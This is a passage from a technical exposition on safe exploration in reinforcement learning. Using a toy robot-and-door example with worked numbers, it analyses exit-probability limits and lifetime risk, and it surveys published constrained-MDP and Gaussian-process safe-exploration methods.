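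In this situation, the limit increases the robot's reward. An R-max robot with no limit would try a door on every first visit to the lobby and earn 5.20. More generally, an agent that plans optimistically within the limit earns at least V_in − H × κ. The predicted reward of its plan is at least V_in, because it could choose to stay inside. At most H × κ of that prediction comes from assumptions about what follows an exit, and the agent does earn the rest. A small κ therefore limits how much reward the agent can lose or gain by exploring.

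### What the robot loses

In the original building, which has one door, the best policy that never opens the door earns 5.95 per shift. The robot walks at step 1. If it reaches the workshop, it works for the rest of the shift, which contributes 0.8 × 9 × 0.7 = 5.04. If it lands in the lobby instead, it goes back and earns 4.55 on average in the time left, which adds 0.91.

The optimal policy differs only in the lobby, where the robot goes through the door at step 2. This earns nothing on that step and a total of 8 over the next eight, so the policy's value is 5.04 + 0.2 × 8 = 6.64. With a limit of κ = 0.05, the robot can open the door only a quarter of the times it is in the lobby, so it earns 5.95 plus a quarter of the difference between 5.95 and 6.64, or about 6.12.

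The table shows other limits and how long the robot needs under each to open the door 100 times, assuming a visit threshold of m = 100.

| Exit limit κ | Reward per shift | Loss per shift | Bound on the loss | Shifts until the door is known | Total loss over those shifts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.20 | 6.64 | 0 | 0 | 500 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 6.30 | 0.34 | 1.0 | 1,000 | 345 |
| 0.05 | 6.12 | 0.52 | 1.5 | 2,000 | 1,034 |
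| 0.01 | 5.99 | 0.65 | 1.9 | 10,000 | 6,548 |
| 0 | 5.95 | 0.69 | 2.0 | never | no end |

In every row with a loss, the actual loss is about a third of the bound. The bound covers the case where the robot exits at the first step, gets full reward from then on, and would have earned nothing from the known alternatives. Here the robot exits at step 2, gets nothing for the step through the door, and could have earned 4.55 by turning back. Each exit therefore gains 8 − 4.55, or about 3.45, over turning back, while the bound allows for a gain of 10.

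This figure of 3.45 is the constraint's Lagrange multiplier, the rate at which the best attainable reward rises as the limit is relaxed. It is also the penalty per exit at which the robot would get the same total reward from opening the door as from turning back. Once κ reaches 0.2, the multiplier falls to zero because the optimal policy would not use a larger allowance. In a task with several unknown pairs, the best policy uses its allowance on the most valuable exits first, so the multiplier can only fall as κ grows, and tightening the limit by a given amount loses the most reward when the limit is already strict.

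The multiplier is useful to a designer who can express harm in units of reward. Each passage through the door damages the robot with probability 0.1, so the extra 3.45 is worth the risk only if the damage is equivalent to losing less than about 34.5 units of reward, roughly the reward from five shifts. The robot can't make this comparison, because it knows neither the damage nor the room's reward. If it assumes the maximum reward for the room, its linear program gives a multiplier of 4.45, and if it assumes that an exit is worth nothing, the multiplier is zero.

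Some design choices use up part of the allowance, and the multiplier also gives the reward lost as a result. Reducing κ by 0.01 to allow for errors in the estimates lowers the robot's reward by 0.034 per shift. If the designer forbids coin tosses, the robot can use the plan that opens the door only on the second arrival at the lobby. Its reward is then 6.06 instead of 6.12, partly because only seven steps are left by that time.

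The last two columns show where the limit reduces the robot's reward most. At κ = 0.05, the robot needs 2,000 shifts before the door is known, compared with 500 without a limit. Over those 2,000 shifts it forgoes 1,034 units of reward, about as much as 156 optimal shifts yield. Lowering κ increases both the loss per shift and the number of shifts, so cutting κ to a fifth makes the total loss more than six times as large.

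### When the known set has a gap

The bound can fail if the known set isn't closed. Suppose again that the way back from the lobby is still unknown, so walking carries a 0.2 chance of an exit. Only staying in the corridor all shift is sure to avoid an exit, and that earns a total reward of 4.

If the robot walks in the quarter of shifts that κ = 0.05 allows, and makes the best choice in the lobby, it earns 4 + 0.25 × 2.64 = 4.66. The limit reduces its reward by 1.98 per shift, more than the maximum of 1.5 given by the formula for a closed set. Each unit of exit probability is now worth 13.2 in reward, almost four times as much as before and more than the maximum reward for an episode.

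This is because the limit now keeps the robot away from the workshop, which it knows perfectly well. The robot can't reach the workshop without risking the lobby, so it has to use its small allowance to reach known rewards as well as to explore. In such a task, learning one way back can be worth more than learning what is behind the door. Adding that single pair to the known set raises the robot's reward under the same limit from 4.66 to 6.12.

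### Losses that become permanent

When the known set is closed, the value inequality also limits how much a permitted policy can gain by leaving it. A policy with an exit probability of at most κ earns at most V_K(π) + H × κ, and so at most V_in + H × κ. If κ is below ε/H, exits can add less than ε to the reward. If the best policy that stays inside is 2ε short of the optimum, every permitted policy will then be more than ε short until the known set changes.

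The shortfall can be permanent, depending on how the agent applies the limit. Suppose a designer adds a test to E3 that rejects any exploration policy with an exit probability above κ, and suppose the best inside policy falls short of the optimum by more than ε. By the explore-or-exploit lemma, the optimal policy then exits with probability greater than ε/H. E3's exploration policy maximises the chance of exiting, so it exits at least as often. If κ is below ε/H, the test rejects this policy and the agent goes back to its best inside policy. It then gathers no data about unknown pairs, so the same rejection happens in every later episode and the agent stays more than ε short of the optimum forever.

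The agent can keep exploring within the limit by choosing at random between an exploration policy and one that stays inside the known set. If the exploration policy leaves the known set with probability 0.2 and the limit κ is 0.01, the agent can follow it with probability 1/20 in each episode. The known set then grows slowly. If the designer allows only deterministic plans, the agent can't randomize this way, and the loss of reward can become permanent if every plan that reaches an unknown state-action pair does so with probability above κ. The loss also becomes permanent if the planner assigns no value to leaving the known set.

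With the coin, the limit slows the agent's learning. Strehl and colleagues use the fact that the number of tosses needed to collect k heads from a coin that lands heads with probability p is roughly proportional to k/p. In their proof, an agent that is acting poorly has a probability of at least ε/(2V_max) of learning something within each planning horizon. An agent that may exit only with a smaller probability κ waits longer for each new piece of data, so its learning time grows in proportion to 1/κ, as in the table.

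How much such a delay matters depends on how performance is measured. Kearns and Singh note that when performance is a long-run average, a learner can recover from "youthful mistakes", because a poor start counts for less and less over time. Over a million shifts, the robot's loss of 1,034 units averages about 0.001 per shift. When later rewards count for less, early losses matter most, and good performance later can't make up for them. A permanent shortfall lowers performance under both measures, however long the robot works.

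### The same loss in learning from a fixed record

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent has to choose a policy from a fixed record of someone else's actions, without trying anything itself. This is like an exit limit of zero with a known set that can never grow. Most guarantees for offline learning assume that the record covers the actions of a good policy. *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (Yin and Wang, 2021) also proves a guarantee for records that may cover very little, such as those of a doctor who gives every patient the same treatment.

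Yin and Wang's analysis uses the same kind of copy and treats the pairs missing from the record as unknown. They show that a policy's value in the copy is never higher than its true value, and is lower by at most the sum, over all steps, of the chance that the policy has already left the record. This is a sharper form of the value inequality, because H × p(π) counts the whole episode for every exit, while their sum counts only the steps that are left. For the robot's optimal policy, which exits at step 2 with probability 0.2, the sum is 9 × 0.2 = 1.8 instead of 2.

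Their bound on the agent's loss has two main parts. The first comes from errors in estimating the pairs in the record, and it shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of episodes. The second is the sum just described, calculated for the optimal policy. It doesn't shrink with more data from the same source. For example, a doctor who never tries a second treatment provides no evidence about it, even after a million patients. This second part is zero if the record contains every pair the optimal policy uses, and it never exceeds H.

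Some earlier bounds for incomplete records were much looser. Yin and Wang note that one of them allows a loss on the order of H² when the record lacks at least one pair at every step. For a ten-step episode with rewards of at most 1, that bound is about 100, although no agent could lose more than 10. They similarly criticize MOReL, an offline method for neural networks with a guarantee that depends on how soon a policy reaches unknown pairs.

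Yin and Wang count a pair as covered after a single visit, and their algorithm lowers the pair's estimated value by a margin that shrinks with more visits. E3 and R-max instead use a threshold of m visits, so they treat a pair that the agent has taken m − 1 times as unknown, just like one it has never taken. Raising m makes the estimated exit probability more reliable, but it also moves pairs out of the known set. The optimal policy's exit probability p* then rises or stays the same, and so does the bound on the reward lost under a given κ. If the robot's designer raised m so far that the way back from the lobby no longer counted as known, the robot's reward at κ = 0.05 would fall from 6.12 to at most 4.66.

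## How much harm does the limit prevent over a whole training run?

An exit limit applies to each episode separately, and a training run can last for thousands of episodes. If the robot's chance of an exit is the full κ = 0.05 in every shift, its chance of getting through 20 shifts without one is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36, and its chance of getting through 100 is about 0.006. Over a run that long, the robot will almost certainly open the door, and the harm that follows depends on how often it has to do so and on whether anyone intervenes.

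### Ten incidents at any limit

The door becomes known after 100 passages. Each passage damages the robot with probability 0.1, so learning about the door causes ten incidents on average. The exit limit changes only how quickly these incidents occur, which is within about 500 shifts when κ = 0.2 and within about 2,000 when κ = 0.05. For any unknown pair, the expected harm from trying it m times is m times its harm rate, no matter how spread out the attempts are.

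The limit controls the rate of harm. An unknown transition can harm the agent only in an episode that contains an exit, so the chance of such harm is at most κ per episode. While learning with κ = 0.05, the robot has an average of 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 incidents per shift, compared with 0.02 if it opened the door on every first arrival at the lobby.

Once the door is known, the limit no longer restricts the robot's use of it, and the robot has 0.02 incidents per shift. Over 10,000 shifts, the robot has about 200 incidents with no limit and 170 with κ = 0.05. It avoids those 30 incidents only because it uses the door less during the first 2,000 shifts. The robot gives up about 34.5 units of reward for each incident it avoids this way, the same as if it kept the door shut at any other time.

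A slower rate of incidents is more useful if someone is monitoring the robot. Suppose staff inspect it at fixed intervals and seal the door as soon as they find damage. The table shows how many incidents the robot suffers, on average, before they seal the door.

| Exit limit κ | Inspection after every shift | Every 100 shifts | Every 500 shifts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.20 | 1.0 | 2.3 | 10.0 |
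| 0.05 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| 0.01 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.3 |

The first incident happens under every limit. A strict limit prevents further incidents that would otherwise occur before the staff notice the first, so it helps most when damage is slow to show. Running many robots at once removes much of this benefit because they complete shifts faster. If 100 robots share their visit counts and each works one shift a day, they complete 2,000 shifts in 20 days.

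If the first incident destroyed the robot, the limit would only postpone its loss. The robot would last 50 shifts on average with κ = 0.2 and 200 with κ = 0.05. Under either limit, its chance of surviving all 100 passages would be 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about one in 38,000.

### A limit for the agent's whole life

A designer who cannot accept even one incident has to limit the chance that the agent ever exits. The designer can do this by giving each episode i its own limit κᵢ, with the limits summing to at most δ. The chance that the first exit happens in episode i is at most κᵢ, so the chance that an exit ever happens is at most δ. Until the first exit, the agent takes only known pairs, so the known set does not grow. With probability at least 1 − δ, the agent therefore never leaves its first known set.

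For example, the limits κᵢ = 0.05/(i(i + 1)) start at 0.025 and 0.0083 and add up to 0.05 over infinitely many shifts. The expected number of shifts in which the robot goes through the door is then at most 0.05 over its life. By Markov's inequality, the chance that it ever goes through in 100 or more shifts is at most 0.05/100, or one in 2,000. In practice, the robot can extend its knowledge only by inferring what an untried action would do or by getting outside help, such as from a mentor.

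A schedule between the two extremes doesn't solve the problem. The limits κᵢ = 0.05/i shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without bound, so a robot that used them fully would keep exiting forever. The expected number of exits in its first million shifts is only 0.72. The robot would lose the lifetime guarantee and still learn almost nothing about the door.

A lifetime limit also needs better estimates than a limit for one episode. An outcome too rare to appear in the visit counts may be a negligible risk in any one shift, but a robot that repeats the same action for years will probably encounter it.

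The same issue arises with limits on entering unsafe states. Mazumdar, Wisniewski and Bujorianu (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Stochastic Stopping Time*, criticise a definition of safety that limits the chance of being in an unsafe state at each moment, because an agent in a process that never stops will eventually visit an unsafe state with probability 1. Their proof assumes the same chance b at every step, so the chance of a first visit at step t is (1 − b)ᵗ⁻¹b, and these chances add up to 1. The argument fails if the chance shrinks fast enough, as it does under a lifetime limit. They propose ending each episode at a goal or an unsafe state and limiting the chance that the unsafe state comes first. This limits the risk within one episode, but the risk still accumulates across episodes.

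### Agents that must try everything

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* proves a much more general result about agents that act forever without restarts. The environment need not be an MDP, and the agent knows only that a computer could calculate the environment's probabilities. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment, its expected future reward approaches the best available from its current position with probability 1. The paper also covers a weaker kind of agent, which must meet this standard only on average over time.

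The theorem's one assumption about the real environment, called the No Heaven Assumption, is that no course of action leads to nearly the maximum reward forever. If this holds and the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, then with probability 1 any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event is accessible if the agent keeps returning to some recognisable situation from which following a fixed plan for a fixed number of steps would cause the event with a probability greater than some ε.

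The event may be the agent's own destruction. If that becomes inaccessible, the paper calls the agent incapacitated, because a real-world agent that cannot destroy itself must have lost much of its ability to act.

The proof first shows that the agent must try every plan infinitely many times. Suppose it tries some plan nine times and never again. There is a computable environment that behaves exactly like the real one up to that point, but gives the maximum reward forever after a tenth attempt. The agent can't tell the two apart, so it doesn't make a tenth attempt in either. By the No Heaven Assumption, its reward stays below the maximum in the real environment, and therefore also in the other one, where a better plan was always available. This contradicts the starting assumption that the agent is optimal in every computable environment. If each attempt at a plan has a chance of at least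 ε of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which falls to zero as n grows.

The result does not apply directly to R-max or to the robot. Both are designed for a finite MDP with fixed transition probabilities, so they can stop experimenting with a state-action pair after m visits. If each passage through the door had a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying the robot, the robot would have a 99% chance of surviving the 100 passages it needs. Destruction becomes certain only for an agent that must also allow for environments whose rules could change after any number of attempts. For such an agent, a constant exit limit can delay destruction but not prevent it. A lifetime limit can prevent it with high probability, but the agent must then give up asymptotic optimality.

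The paper gives an example of an agent that stops exploring. The agent can choose an option that always gives a reward of 0.5, or one that gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on. It initially believes there is a 50% chance that the second option will never give a reward. Trying this option at the start has an expected value of 0.5875, more than the 0.5 from the safe option. After a failed attempt at step 100, the agent is 99% sure that the second option will never give a reward. Another attempt is now worth at most about 0.455, so the agent stops trying, even though it may be missing out on twice the reward forever. Given the theorem, the paper describes it as reasonable for an agent to stop exploring when the risk is no longer worth taking. It also argues that researchers on safe exploration need to define their goals more precisely, because familiar ones such as asymptotic optimality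 are unsuitable.

### Is the unknown more dangerous than the known?

How much harm an exit limit prevents depends on how closely the line between known and unknown matches the line between harmful and harmless.

A record of harmless tries does not rule out rare harm. If an action does harm with probability h, the chance of 100 harmless tries is (1 − h)¹⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when h is about 0.03, so 100 harmless tries rule out only harm rates above about 3%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out rates above one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 harmless tries.

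Such low rates matter because the agent takes known actions so often. Suppose each step of work in the workshop damages the robot with probability 0.01, a rate that 100 visits may well fail to reveal. The robot works at least 7.2 steps per shift on average, so it would suffer an average of at least 0.072 incidents per shift in the workshop. That is more than 14 times the rate caused by the door under κ = 0.05, and the exit limit does not reduce it.

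Many unknown pairs are harmless. If only one exit in 100 leads to harm, the agent can exit in every episode and suffer harm in 1% of them. A designer willing to accept that rate doesn't need an exit limit, which would reduce reward and slow learning. But the designer would have to know the one-in-100 figure, and nobody has estimated the transitions it describes.

The fact that a transition is unknown is a better sign of danger when the initial set of known transitions comes from people. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* points out that, in many complex environments, a human may never take some very dangerous sequences of actions, even if they could not recognise the danger, because the sequences are complex and unfamiliar. An agent that mostly stays within recorded human behaviour avoids those sequences too, but it also avoids everything harmless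 that people had no reason to try.

### Limiting the chance of a forbidden state

If the designer can specify what counts as harm, the agent can limit harm directly. It still has to learn which policies cause harm, and the available guarantees depend on what the designer can tell it beforehand.

Mazumdar and colleagues call a state p-safe under a policy if an agent starting there has at most a probability p of reaching a forbidden state before a goal state. This is like the exit probability, with forbidden states in place of unknown pairs, and the agent can find the best policy with a similar linear program. In their 2024 method, the designer has to identify the forbidden states, give an upper limit on episode length, and supply, for each state next to a forbidden one, an action that never leads into it.

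A later paper, *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Problems with Entropy Regularization* (Mazumdar, Wisniewski and Bujorianu, 2026), relaxes this last requirement. The safe action may now lead to a forbidden state with probability up to p divided by the maximum episode length. The agent builds a baseline policy from these actions. Before each episode, it looks for a better policy whose estimated risk, plus a margin for uncertainty, is at most p, and it uses the baseline if it finds none. Its policy is p-safe with probability at least 1 − 2δ, where the designer chooses δ.

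The agent's regret is the total performance it loses compared with the best p-safe policy. For S states, A actions and episodes of at most H steps, regret over K episodes grows at most roughly as S√(AH³K) divided by the gap between p and the baseline's risk. This bound becomes useless when the baseline's risk is close to p. A second version of the algorithm favours policies that spread their choices over more actions, which removes the gap from the bound and makes performance vary less between episodes.

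The authors tested both versions on a task with five states and p = 0.5. The best permitted policy chooses randomly in the starting state and reaches the forbidden state in about half of all episodes. Averaged over five runs, both algorithms stayed within the limit throughout. However, the uncertainty margin can be very conservative. In a run of 10,000 episodes with δ = 0.01, the formula requires the agent to try at least one action in the starting state more than 4,000 times before any policy other than the baseline can qualify.

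A p-safe policy can take the maximum allowed risk in every episode, as can a policy with an exit limit. At p = 0.05, 2,000 episodes can include 100 visits to forbidden states without violating the guarantee.

### Zero violation and unavoidable violation

A guarantee of "zero violation" can also allow harm. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives each action an unknown cost and defines a violation as an expected total cost per episode above a threshold τ. If damage has a cost of 1 and τ is 0.05, a policy that damages the robot in 5% of shifts has zero violation.

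Their first algorithm needs a policy that the designer already knows is strictly safe, meaning that its expected cost c₀ is below τ. The agent follows this policy until its estimates are accurate enough to show that other policies are safe. It then considers only policies whose pessimistic cost estimate is at most τ, and chooses the one with the highest optimistic reward estimate. With probability at least 1 − δ, it meets the cost limit in every episode. The reward it loses grows roughly as H³√(S³AK)/(τ − c₀).

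The second algorithm needs only the value c₀ and a guarantee that a policy with this cost exists. The agent may exceed the limit in early episodes, but its total violation stays below a constant that does not depend on the number of episodes, K. Earlier algorithms of this kind allowed violations that grew in proportion to √K. But episodes below the limit can offset episodes above it in the new total, so the bound doesn't restrict how far a single episode can exceed the limit.

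The proven bounds are also loose. For a task with 10 states, 2 actions, 10 steps and τ − c₀ = 1, the bound on lost reward falls below the maximum possible loss only after about 20 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms.

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (Xiong, Du and Huang, 2023) counts violations so that safe steps can't offset them. Each state has an unknown cost, and every visit to a state whose cost is above τ adds the excess to the total violation. The designer doesn't need to supply a safe action, but some policy must exist that never reaches an unsafe state.

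The agent starts by assuming that every state and action is safe. It lists the next states it has seen after each action, and works backwards from the states that now appear unsafe. A state is potentially unsafe if every action there can lead to an unsafe or potentially unsafe state. Where it can, the agent chooses actions that avoid all such states. It can still reach a next state that is not on its list, but it then adds that state, so this can happen at most S²AH times.

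Over T steps, the total violation grows roughly as √(ST) + S²AH². For 10,000 episodes of the ten-step task, the two terms are 1,000 and 20,000, again ignoring constants and logarithms. If every unsafe state exceeds the threshold by at least a fixed amount, the agent can identify these states faster, and its total violation stops growing with T.

Xiong and colleagues also prove that some violation is unavoidable when an agent has to discover for itself which states are unsafe. Any algorithm whose expected regret is at most HK/24 in every task must have an expected violation of order √(ST) in at least one. This is consistent with the constant bound for clearly unsafe states, because the hardest tasks contain states whose costs are only slightly above the threshold. It is also consistent with the zero-violation result of Liu and colleagues, because their agent starts with a safe policy and their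 limit applies to the expected cost of an episode rather than to each visit.

### Risk as a matter of belief

*Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2023) gives the agent initial beliefs about its transitions, which it updates as it gathers data. The agent can see which states within a few steps are unsafe. For each action, it estimates the risk of entering an unsafe state soon, assuming that it acts as safely as possible afterwards. It also estimates the variance, V, of its belief about this risk. It then adds √(VC/(1 − C)) to the estimated risk to get an upper bound on the true risk that holds with confidence C. With C = 0.95, this adds about 4.4 standard deviations. The agent chooses among the actions whose upper bound is below a limit, or takes the least risky action if there are none.

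The paper's theorem shows that the risk estimates converge to the true risk if the agent visits every reachable state-action pair infinitely often. This result has little bearing on safety during learning, because the safeguard is supposed to keep the agent from ever visiting some of those pairs.

The main experiment used a slippery bridge on a 20 × 20 grid, where 4% of moves went in a random wrong direction. The table gives averages over ten agents for the version with five actions.

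| Initial beliefs | Risk limit | Episodes | Reached the goal | Entered an unsafe state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary learner with a penalty for danger | none | 1,500 | 414.6 | 990.5 |
| No information | 0.33 | 500 | 404.3 | 54.2 |
| No information | 0.01 | 1,500 | 506.0 | 417.9 |
| Roughly correct, too pessimistic | 0.01 | 500 | 384.6 | 0.5 |
| Accurate | 0.01 | 500 | 407.4 | 14.4 |
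| Accurate | 0.0033 | 500 | 421.3 | 1.1 |

The safeguard greatly reduced harm in most cases, but agents without initial information did worse with the stricter limit. They entered unsafe states in 28% of episodes with a limit of 0.01 and in 11% with a limit of 0.33. Near danger, such an agent judged every action too risky and picked one at random. If the result was harmless, that action then looked safest, so the agent repeated it on every later visit. One agent kept choosing to stay where it was until it slipped off the square. An agent with an exit limit could get stuck in a similar way if it took the least risky action whenever no policy met the limit.

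The agents with accurate beliefs entered unsafe states in 2.9% of episodes, although their limit was 1%. That limit applied to only the next two steps, while crossing the bridge took at least 22. The pessimistic agents did better because they put the chance of slipping in a particular wrong direction at 6.25% instead of the true 1%, and so kept further from the edge. Mitta and colleagues conclude that an agent with any guarantee of safety may be unable to explore every state.

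### Using both limits

None of these methods would help the current robot, because it has no signal that the door causes damage. Suppose the designer installs a damage sensor and allows at most 0.01 expected incidents per shift. Once the robot has learned the damage rate, it can go through the door in at most 10% of shifts, which still earns it 6.30 per shift. Over 10,000 shifts, it suffers at most 100 incidents on average, compared with 170 under an exit limit of 0.05 alone.

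Each limit adds one constraint to the robot's linear program, so the designer can use both. The exit limit allows about ten incidents in the 2,000 shifts before the door is known, and the damage limit allows at most 80 in the remaining 8,000. The exit limit also restricts actions that might cause a kind of damage the sensor cannot detect, but only until those actions become known.

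## Can a learner come to know a transition without taking it?

An agent with a strict lifetime limit will probably never take an unknown pair, so it can't make the pair known by trying it m times. It may still be able to learn about the pair from a known one, if there is a known bound on how much the two differ. Suppose the agent's estimate for a known pair is within an L1 distance of 0.02 of the truth, and the untried pair's transition probabilities differ from the known pair's by at most 0.03. The same estimate is then within 0.05 of the truth for the untried pair, so if the designer requires an accuracy of 0.05, that pair can join the known set without an exit.

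The figure of 0.03 has to come from outside the agent's experience, because the agent has no data on the untried pair. A designer can provide it through analogies between particular pairs, or through a limit on how quickly things change from one state to the next.

### Practising on a low rope

Roderick and colleagues illustrate their algorithm, Analogous Safe-state Exploration (ASE), with Philippe Petit's 1974 tightrope walk between two tall buildings. Anyone planning such a walk would first practise on a similar rope a few feet off the ground. The agent's state consists of the rope it is on and its position along that rope. A step changes its position in the same way on both ropes, so what it learns about steps on the practice rope also holds on the high one.

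A direct comparison of transition probabilities would miss this. Steps on the practice rope lead to positions on the practice rope, and steps on the real rope lead to positions on the real rope. The two distributions have no next state in common, so their L1 distance is 2, the maximum. The designer therefore gives the agent an analogy function, α, which matches each next state of one pair with the equivalent next state of the other. The designer also supplies a distance Δ between 0 and 2 such that

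Σ |T(s′ | s, a) − T(α(s′) | s̃, ã)| ≤ Δ,

where the sum runs over all next states s′, and (s̃, ã) is the pair that the agent compares with (s, a). For two ropes that behave identically, Δ is 0. If the real rope were slightly springier, the designer could allow for that with a small positive Δ.

### Where the agent practises

In this method, negative rewards mark danger. The agent maintains a safe set, a closed set of state-action pairs with no negative rewards. It also maintains a range of plausible transition probabilities for every pair. When it has explored a pair well, the data narrow the range for that pair and for its close analogues, including those it has never taken.

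The agent uses these ranges to compute an optimistic goal policy, which would earn the most if the true probabilities were as favourable as the data allow. An earlier algorithm by Strehl and Littman, Model-Based Interval Estimation (MBIE), follows such a policy directly. ASE first checks whether all the pairs that the agent would expect to visit under the goal policy are in the safe set. If they are, the agent follows the policy.

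If the safe set is missing pairs that the goal policy needs, the agent looks for those at the edge of the set. It then finds pairs inside the set that would provide information about them, and goes there to practise. For the tightrope walker, the goal policy crosses the real rope, so the agent practises the same steps on the low one. An edge pair joins the safe set once the agent can use analogues to show that a safe route leads back from it. By the time the whole goal policy is safe, the agent may be far from that policy's path, so a third policy takes it to the path through the safe set.

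### What the guarantee needs

Roderick and colleagues prove that ASE is "Safe-PAC-MDP" (PAC means "probably approximately correct"). With probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never takes a dangerous pair. With the same probability, a polynomial bounds the number of steps at which the agent's expected future reward is more than ε below that of the best safe policy. This is the same kind of guarantee as a lifetime exit limit, except that the agent's knowledge can grow. The proof relies on five assumptions.

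| Assumption | What can go wrong without it |
| --- | --- |
| The designer supplies a safe set that contains the starting state and lets the agent travel between any two of its states | The first action could be dangerous, or the agent could get stuck before it has learned enough |
| All pairs the agent is meant to learn about have a safe way there and a safe way back | The agent could enter a harmless area with no safe way out and miss better rewards forever |
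| Travel within such a set takes at most polynomial time | Trips between the practice area and the place of interest could take exponentially long |
| Every possible outcome has at least a known minimum probability, p_min | The agent could never be sure it had seen every outcome of an action |
| Every pair on some safe way back from the edge has a close analogue in the safe set | The safe set could stop growing while better rewards remain outside it |

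The minimum probability deals with the rare outcomes that a visit threshold can miss. If every possible outcome has a probability of at least 0.01, then after 917 tries the chance that the agent has missed a particular one is below 1 in 10,000.

The last assumption is the most demanding, because it requires Δ to be at most p_min/4. If the estimates from practice are also accurate to within p_min/4, the total error for the untried pair is at most p_min/2, just small enough to separate impossible outcomes from those with a probability of at least p_min. If p_min is 0.01, analogues may differ by no more than 0.0025 on a scale that goes up to 2. Roderick and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may seem stringent, but argue that an agent needs it to come close to the best safe policy.

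The travel assumption is milder than their example suggests. In a corridor where every action moves the agent forward or back with equal probability, covering a distance of n steps takes about n² moves, which is polynomial, not exponential as they say. The corridor would break the assumption only if it pushed the agent backwards. If the agent moved back three times out of four, the time would grow roughly as 3ⁿ.

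The proof also assumes that the analogies are correct, and the algorithm doesn't test them. If the real rope sways in the wind and the designer has set Δ to 0, the agent may certify a crossing where it can fall.

The theoretical learning time is as impractical as in the older proofs. For 10 states, 2 actions, a discount of 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the formula for m gives about six trillion visits per state-action pair, ignoring constants. Roderick and colleagues say they did not aim for a tight bound, and they used experiments to measure efficiency.

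### Islands and platforms

The first test environment was a grid with five islands of safe cells surrounded by dangerous cells. The agent had to jump from island to island to reach a goal, and its moves had random outcomes. Two state-action pairs were analogous if they had the same action and nearby states. The second environment was a platform game in which some jumps made it impossible for the agent to avoid falling off an edge later. Here analogous pairs had the same action and the same type of surface (sand, ice or concrete), and could differ only in horizontal position.

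Roderick and colleagues compared ASE with MBIE, R-max and ε-greedy, which usually takes the action that looks best and sometimes a random one. They let all three use the analogies because learning would have taken too long without them. They also built versions of R-max and ε-greedy that stayed within the safe set, and a version of ASE that expanded the set in every direction. The table shows the average number of unsafe states each agent reached.

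| Algorithm | Island grid | Platform game |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R-max | 5,016 | 542 |
| ε-greedy | 915 | 768 |
| MBIE | 85 | 83 |
| ASE and the three other safe versions | 0 | 0 |

The safe agents used analogies and also refused any action they could not yet certify. The first three algorithms had the analogies too, but without this rule they were not safe. Among the safe agents, ASE took far fewer suboptimal steps before settling on a good policy, because it explored only what its goal required. In the platform game, it explored just the right-hand side of its initial safe set, towards the goal, while the safe version of R-max explored much more of the set. Both environments were designed to have reliable analogies, so the results do not show how ASE would perform if an analogy were wrong.

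### Certifying a neighbour by smoothness

A designer can avoid writing out analogies by assuming that nearby states are similar. A function is Lipschitz continuous with constant L if its values at two states never differ by more than L times the distance between them.

Suppose a robot weighs 200 kg, and its sensors show that the floor at one spot can carry 500 kg. If the robot assumes that the floor's strength changes by at most 100 kg per metre, it can infer that a spot 3 metres away can carry at least 500 − 100 × 3 = 200 kg. It can therefore certify every spot within 3 metres without standing on it. But if the strength actually falls by 150 kg per metre in one direction, the floor 3 metres that way can carry only 50 kg, and the robot will fall through a spot it has certified. With the correct constant of 150, it would have certified only the first 2 metres. A constant of 300 would also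 have been safe, but the robot would have certified only 1 metre and needed more measurements to cover the same floor.

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, built an algorithm called SafeMDP on this rule. Their agent knows exactly where each action leads, but it doesn't know the safety value of each state, which must be at least h. It takes noisy measurements and fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an estimate and a margin of uncertainty for every state. The margin is usually narrow near the measurements and wide far from them. If l(s′) is the lower end of the range at a certified state s′, the agent can certify a state s at distance d when

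l(s′) − L × d ≥ h.

The agent also requires a safe route to the new state and back. It takes its next measurement at the certified state with the widest range, out of those where a favourable result could certify something new. Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never enters an unsafe state and eventually certifies everything it can safely reach, up to a chosen accuracy.

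In simulation, SafeMDP guided a rover that could climb slopes of up to 30° across a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars, modelled from elevation data. The algorithm treated climbs steeper than 25° as unsafe. In 525 rounds it explored over 80% of the area that the rover could safely reach. A version that did not check whether the rover could return soon got stuck, and one that ignored slopes attempted an unsafe action at the edge of a crater.

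The test didn't use the settings that the theorem requires. The rover certified states from the Gaussian process alone, using a range of about 1.4 standard deviations on either side of the estimate. For 100 measurements and δ = 0.05, the theorem's formula would give more than 360, even if the term for how much the measurements can reveal were as low as 1. Turchetta and colleagues describe their narrower range as aiming for safety in each round rather than over the whole run. The result therefore supports the method in practice but doesn't demonstrate the guarantee.

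SafeMDP explores wherever it safely can, regardless of reward. *Safe Exploration and Optimization of Constrained MDPs Using Gaussian Processes* (Wachi, Sui and colleagues, 2018) uses reward to direct the exploration. Its agent classifies states as safe, unsafe or uncertain. It computes the value of its plans once assuming that all uncertain states are safe, and once assuming that they are all unsafe. A large difference between the two values means that learning more about safety could greatly increase the reward. The agent favours moves with such a difference, but enters only states certified as safe.

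On 100 random grids, the agent of Wachi and colleagues earned on average 77% of the reward of an agent that knew all rewards and safety values beforehand, and explored 7.4% of the grid. SafeMDP earned 70% and explored 10.6%. On a large simulated map of Mars, the agent of Wachi and colleagues collected 67 units of reward, about 15% of the 458 collected by an agent with full knowledge.

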